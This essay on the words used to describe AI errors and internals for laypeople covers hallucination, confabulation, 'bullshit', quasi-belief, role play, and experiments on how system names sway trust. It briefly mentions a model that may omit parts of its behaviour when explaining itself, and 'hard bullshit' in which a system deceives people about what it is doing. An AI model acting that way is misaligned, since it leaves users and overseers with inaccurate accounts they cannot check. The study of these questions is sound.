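*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a demanding standard for such a test, called ultra-strong machine learning. To meet it, a system must explain what it has learned in a way that makes people measurably better at a task than they would become by themselves. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied this standard to a strategy for choosing informative examples. People practised on electrical circuits, then tried to use the strategy on two related kinds of problem. Short explanations by experts helped people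 who were stronger at the start. Explanations generated with a language model didn't help, although people rated them more highly than the experts' explanations.

None of these studies taught laypeople a word for a concept that a network has and people lack, so they don't show that such a word would help an applicant predict or challenge a system's decisions, or that it would work better than a plain description. Schut and her co-authors expect that people who aren't grandmasters may need to learn differently.

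Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose teaching through conversation. They imagine a language model with AlphaZero's chess knowledge that finds out what a player already understands, introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles that get gradually harder. The player can ask questions, including ones that use the new word. The researchers worry that laypeople are especially likely to be left behind as models improve, and hope that this kind of patient teaching could help.

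Kim and colleagues list several difficulties with this proposal. The model has to cooperate, and it may leave out important parts of its behaviour. Success is also hard to measure, because every conversation is different. Two applicants refused by the same network could form different ideas of what a new word meant. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end for people to compare, but someone would still have to check that summary against what the network computed.

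## Which new words have been offered to the public and to officials, and do they help?

The new terms that reach the public are mostly old words with new meanings, rather than invented words like "super_chess_37". The best known is "hallucination", which people use when a chatbot states something false as if it were a fact. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells our applicant that she missed a payment in March, when she has never missed one. The bank's word for this error could affect whether she checks the chatbot's other statements, whether she asks again, and whom she blames.

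### What "hallucination" suggests

According to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, researchers first used "hallucination" as a positive term, for programs that sharpened blurred pictures by adding detail the pictures didn't contain. This was useful for face recognition. With the rise of language models, the word came to mean a fault. One common definition is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

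The word "hallucination" now covers errors that have little in common. In an example from *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024), someone asked ChatGPT for two times the derivative of 3x², and it answered 12. The correct answer is 12x, so this looks more like a student's slip than like seeing something that isn't there. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) objects that "hallucination" is a judgment people make when they check whether the output is true. The model generates true and false sentences in the same way. So our applicant can learn from the word that somebody found an error, but not where to expect the next one.

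Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for seeing or hearing something that isn't there. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that the word misdescribes language models, which have no senses. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false details without recognising that they are false. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that people with severe memory problems may fill the gaps with invented memories, which they usually believe and which often fit the rest of their lives. The comparison could help our applicant see that a false detail may fit with everything else the chatbot says.

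Smith and colleagues admit that fewer people know the word "confabulation". They also say that it doesn't imply consciousness, but this is debatable, since a patient who confabulates is a conscious person with a sincere false belief. They chose the word for its precision, but they also tie it to a theory of the brain, likening language models to the left half and a human reviewer to the right half.

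Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject both "hallucinating" and "lying" because each requires some concern with the truth. They borrow "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt says that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds:

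- *Soft bullshit* is text produced without concern for its truth, and without any intention to mislead people about that.
- *Hard bullshit* also involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its designers made it to produce text that looks human, not to represent the world accurately. If ChatGPT has intentions, perhaps because of how people designed it, its output would be hard bullshit, since the design makes it seem concerned with truth.

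Each of these words suggests a different aim, and our applicant might act differently on each. Her reactions in the table are guesses.

| Word | What it suggests the chatbot was doing | What our applicant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Trying to describe the world, but seeing something that isn't there | Treat the error as a rare lapse |
| Confabulation | Trying to remember, and filling a gap | Distrust details even when they fit the story |
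| Bullshit | Producing convincing text, whether or not it is true | Check everything, including statements that turn out to be true |

Checking everything is good advice for someone with a loan at stake, but the word "bullshit" doesn't help her tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one. If the bank made its chatbot look up every payment in her file before mentioning it, the chatbot would care no more about the truth than before, but its statements would depend on the facts. Hicks and colleagues base their argument on what designers built a system to do, so it seems weaker for a system built to check its answers.

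*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects to all three words, arguing that "hallucination" presupposes perception, that "confabulation" and "bullshit" presuppose an agent with some attitude to the truth, and that language models have neither. Hicks and colleagues could reply that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth. But a rock lacks that concern too, so the word must also refer to the impression that the designers wanted to create. In that case, "bullshit" may describe the company's product decisions better than anything inside the model.

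### McDermott's warning

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) objected to programmers borrowing words like "UNDERSTAND" to name parts of their programs. He called these flattering names wishful mnemonics, and "GOAL" was another of his examples, according to a note titled *wishful mnemonics* (2023). In a passage quoted by Bender and Inie (2026) in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, he says that such a programmer "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He recommends calling the part "G0034" instead, and then seeing whether anyone can be convinced that it does some part of understanding.

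The name "desires" for the loan agent's file is of this kind. If the bank renamed the file G0034, it would still contain the sentence "Keep defaults below 3 per cent", and the language model would still read that sentence before writing a plan. Anyone who wants to call it a desire has to point to what the file does. Networks trained on data give people more opportunities to make the mistake McDermott described, because researchers often choose the names after training. The bird model's "leg colour" apparently didn't depend on the leg, which people learned only because Margeloiu and colleagues didn't assume the name was accurate.

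McDermott claims that a name misleads the person who chose it. This is a psychological claim, but he argues for it without testing it in an experiment. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) give it some support in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, where they describe attributing human traits to technology as an automatic and unconscious response that even experts have.

One reply is that people can refine a borrowed word by using it. Physicists took "work" from everyday speech and gave it a mathematical definition. Students learn that holding a heavy box in place involves no work in this sense, however tiring it is. McDermott's position allows this, since he objects to a program's name only until its author has shown that the name fits.

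*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* narrows "confabulation" to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random number that starts the model's choice of words. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, although the instructions were identical. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats because its training data was wrong, false statements made in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

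In this narrow sense, confabulation is something our applicant could test for. Suppose she asks the chatbot ten times which payment she missed. If it names March four times, June three times, and says three times that she missed none, it is confabulating. If it wrongly says March every time, the error has another source. Her file might be wrong, for instance, in which case she should ask the bank to correct it.

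Unfortunately, other researchers have refined the word in the opposite direction. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for wrong answers that a model keeps giving no matter what anyone changes at the time of asking. It uses "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes even though it has the relevant information. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah. By this definition, a model that answers "March" ten times could be confabulating, but one that gives a mixture of answers couldn't be.

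*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" in the narrow sense, in which answers vary. According to *Confabulation* (2024), many researchers use the word interchangeably with "hallucination". So a group that shares a definition and a test can refine a word through use, but a customer who reads that a chatbot "confabulated" cannot tell which sense the writer means, or whether it is worth asking the chatbot again.

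### Keeping the human word but marking the difference

Some philosophers keep the familiar word and qualify it. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" instead of "belief" when a system behaves as a believer would. The bank could say that its agent quasi-believed our applicant had missed a payment, which would support the same predictions as "believed". The prefix's only benefit is that it stops people who know what it means from drawing conclusions about the system's mind. A customer could easily take a quasi-belief to be a weak belief and conclude that the agent wasn't sure about the payment.

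Shanahan suggests describing what a chatbot does as role play. If the bank's chatbot writes "I was worried about your debts", it is playing the part of a worried loan officer. This description is easier to understand than "quasi-belief", and it helps people predict that the chatbot may express different feelings if the bank gives it a different part. But a human actor knows who she is when she isn't acting, so the phrase could suggest that the chatbot also has a real character behind its part. It could also suggest that nothing serious is happening, even though the refusal is real. The term doesn't apply to the credit network, which only produces a score.

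Bender and Inie would rather not describe systems in human terms at all. They object to saying that a system "makes up" facts, which is how Smith and colleagues explain confabulation. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, and what it is good *for* instead of what it is good *at*. The bank would then write "We used a program to score your application" instead of "The AI assessed you". They acknowledge that such wording can feel awkward at first.

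This wording matters to officials because it identifies who acted. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that saying a system "decided" makes responsibility look less clear than saying a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. Officials don't have a settled vocabulary. The GDPR refers to "automated means", while the European Commission's ethics guidelines use "algorithms", "artificial intelligence" and "robots", among other terms.

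### Does the name of a system change how people judge it?

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, collected these examples and tested whether such differences matter. In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated the system it described on scales from 1 to 5. "Artificial intelligence" scored 2.39 for human-like qualities such as intentions and beliefs, against 1.97 for "algorithm" and 1.76 for "computer program". People also rated a computer program as easier to control than artificial intelligence (3.91 against 3.52). But the term made no reliable difference to whether they thought the system would outperform a human at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness.

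These participants had no description of a system, so they may have pictured different things. A person who thinks a computer program is more controllable than artificial intelligence isn't necessarily making a mistake. To address this, the second experiment gave 622 people the same short story and changed only the term for the system. In one version the system judged an employee's performance from recordings of his calls, and in another it assigned a factory worker to check a machine part. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7 for four of the six terms and for a human manager.

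| Who or what decided | Fairness, judging calls | Trust, judging calls | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |

When the system judged calls, the name "algorithm" raised ratings of trust and fairness by nearly half a standard deviation compared with "artificial intelligence." "Sophisticated statistical model" raised trust by almost a full standard deviation, and "computer program" made no reliable difference. But when the system assigned work, people trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" least. The task affected ratings more than the name did. People rated "artificial intelligence" 2.62 points fairer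 when it assigned work than when it judged calls.

A bank could exploit this by telling the long-term resident that it had assessed him with a "sophisticated statistical model". He might find the refusal fairer, but he would learn nothing about h2.

### Human-like language in longer texts

People who read more than a sentence or two seem less sensitive to wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, and analysed the answers of the 718 who passed a reading test. Some read a version with human-like language, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read a version that replaced this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

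Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 measures, including who was to blame when AI caused harm. They used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are with and without an effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on one measure, whether AI would equal human teachers.

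People's views could change within one session, though. After a separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, their opinion of its effect on society became more negative (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change). So a text's content appears to matter more than whether it uses human-like words. The result counts against Brookings' worry about blame, at least for a single reading. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could still build up over years of exposure.

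The results may differ from Langer's because Langer's participants had less other information. They read a few sentences, so the system's name was one of their few clues. A letter refusing someone a loan is much closer to those few sentences than to eight pages of explanation.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, varied the whole message instead of the words. The 470 participants watched either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The effect appeared again nine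 months later in a new sample of 604 people.

This later study also tested behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time overall, and the video they had watched made no reliable difference to this rate. But those who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all participants.

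Catching contradictions improves how people use a system, and none of the other wording experiments described here found such an improvement. The benefit is limited because an answer can be consistent and false. Participants as a whole were no better at resisting Theta's wrong answers than its right ones. The machine video also explained how language models generate text, so that explanation may have helped people more than the word "machine" did.

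### Tested terms and terms with only arguments behind them

There is evidence that "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and the other names in Langer's study change people's reactions, but not that any of them improves understanding. There is also some evidence that presenting language models as machines makes people more careful, though only as part of a video. "Confabulation" in its narrow sense gives researchers a property they can test for, which helps them but not yet the public. The arguments for "bullshit", "quasi-belief" and "role play" are about accuracy, and the experiments above didn't test whether any of these words helps a layperson predict what a chatbot will do.

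The bank could avoid all of these terms and write to our applicant: "Our chatbot sometimes states things that are not in your file. If you ask it again, it may give a different answer. Please check any payment it mentions against your statements." Each term for the chatbot's error suggests part of this advice, but she would have to know the right definition to work it out.
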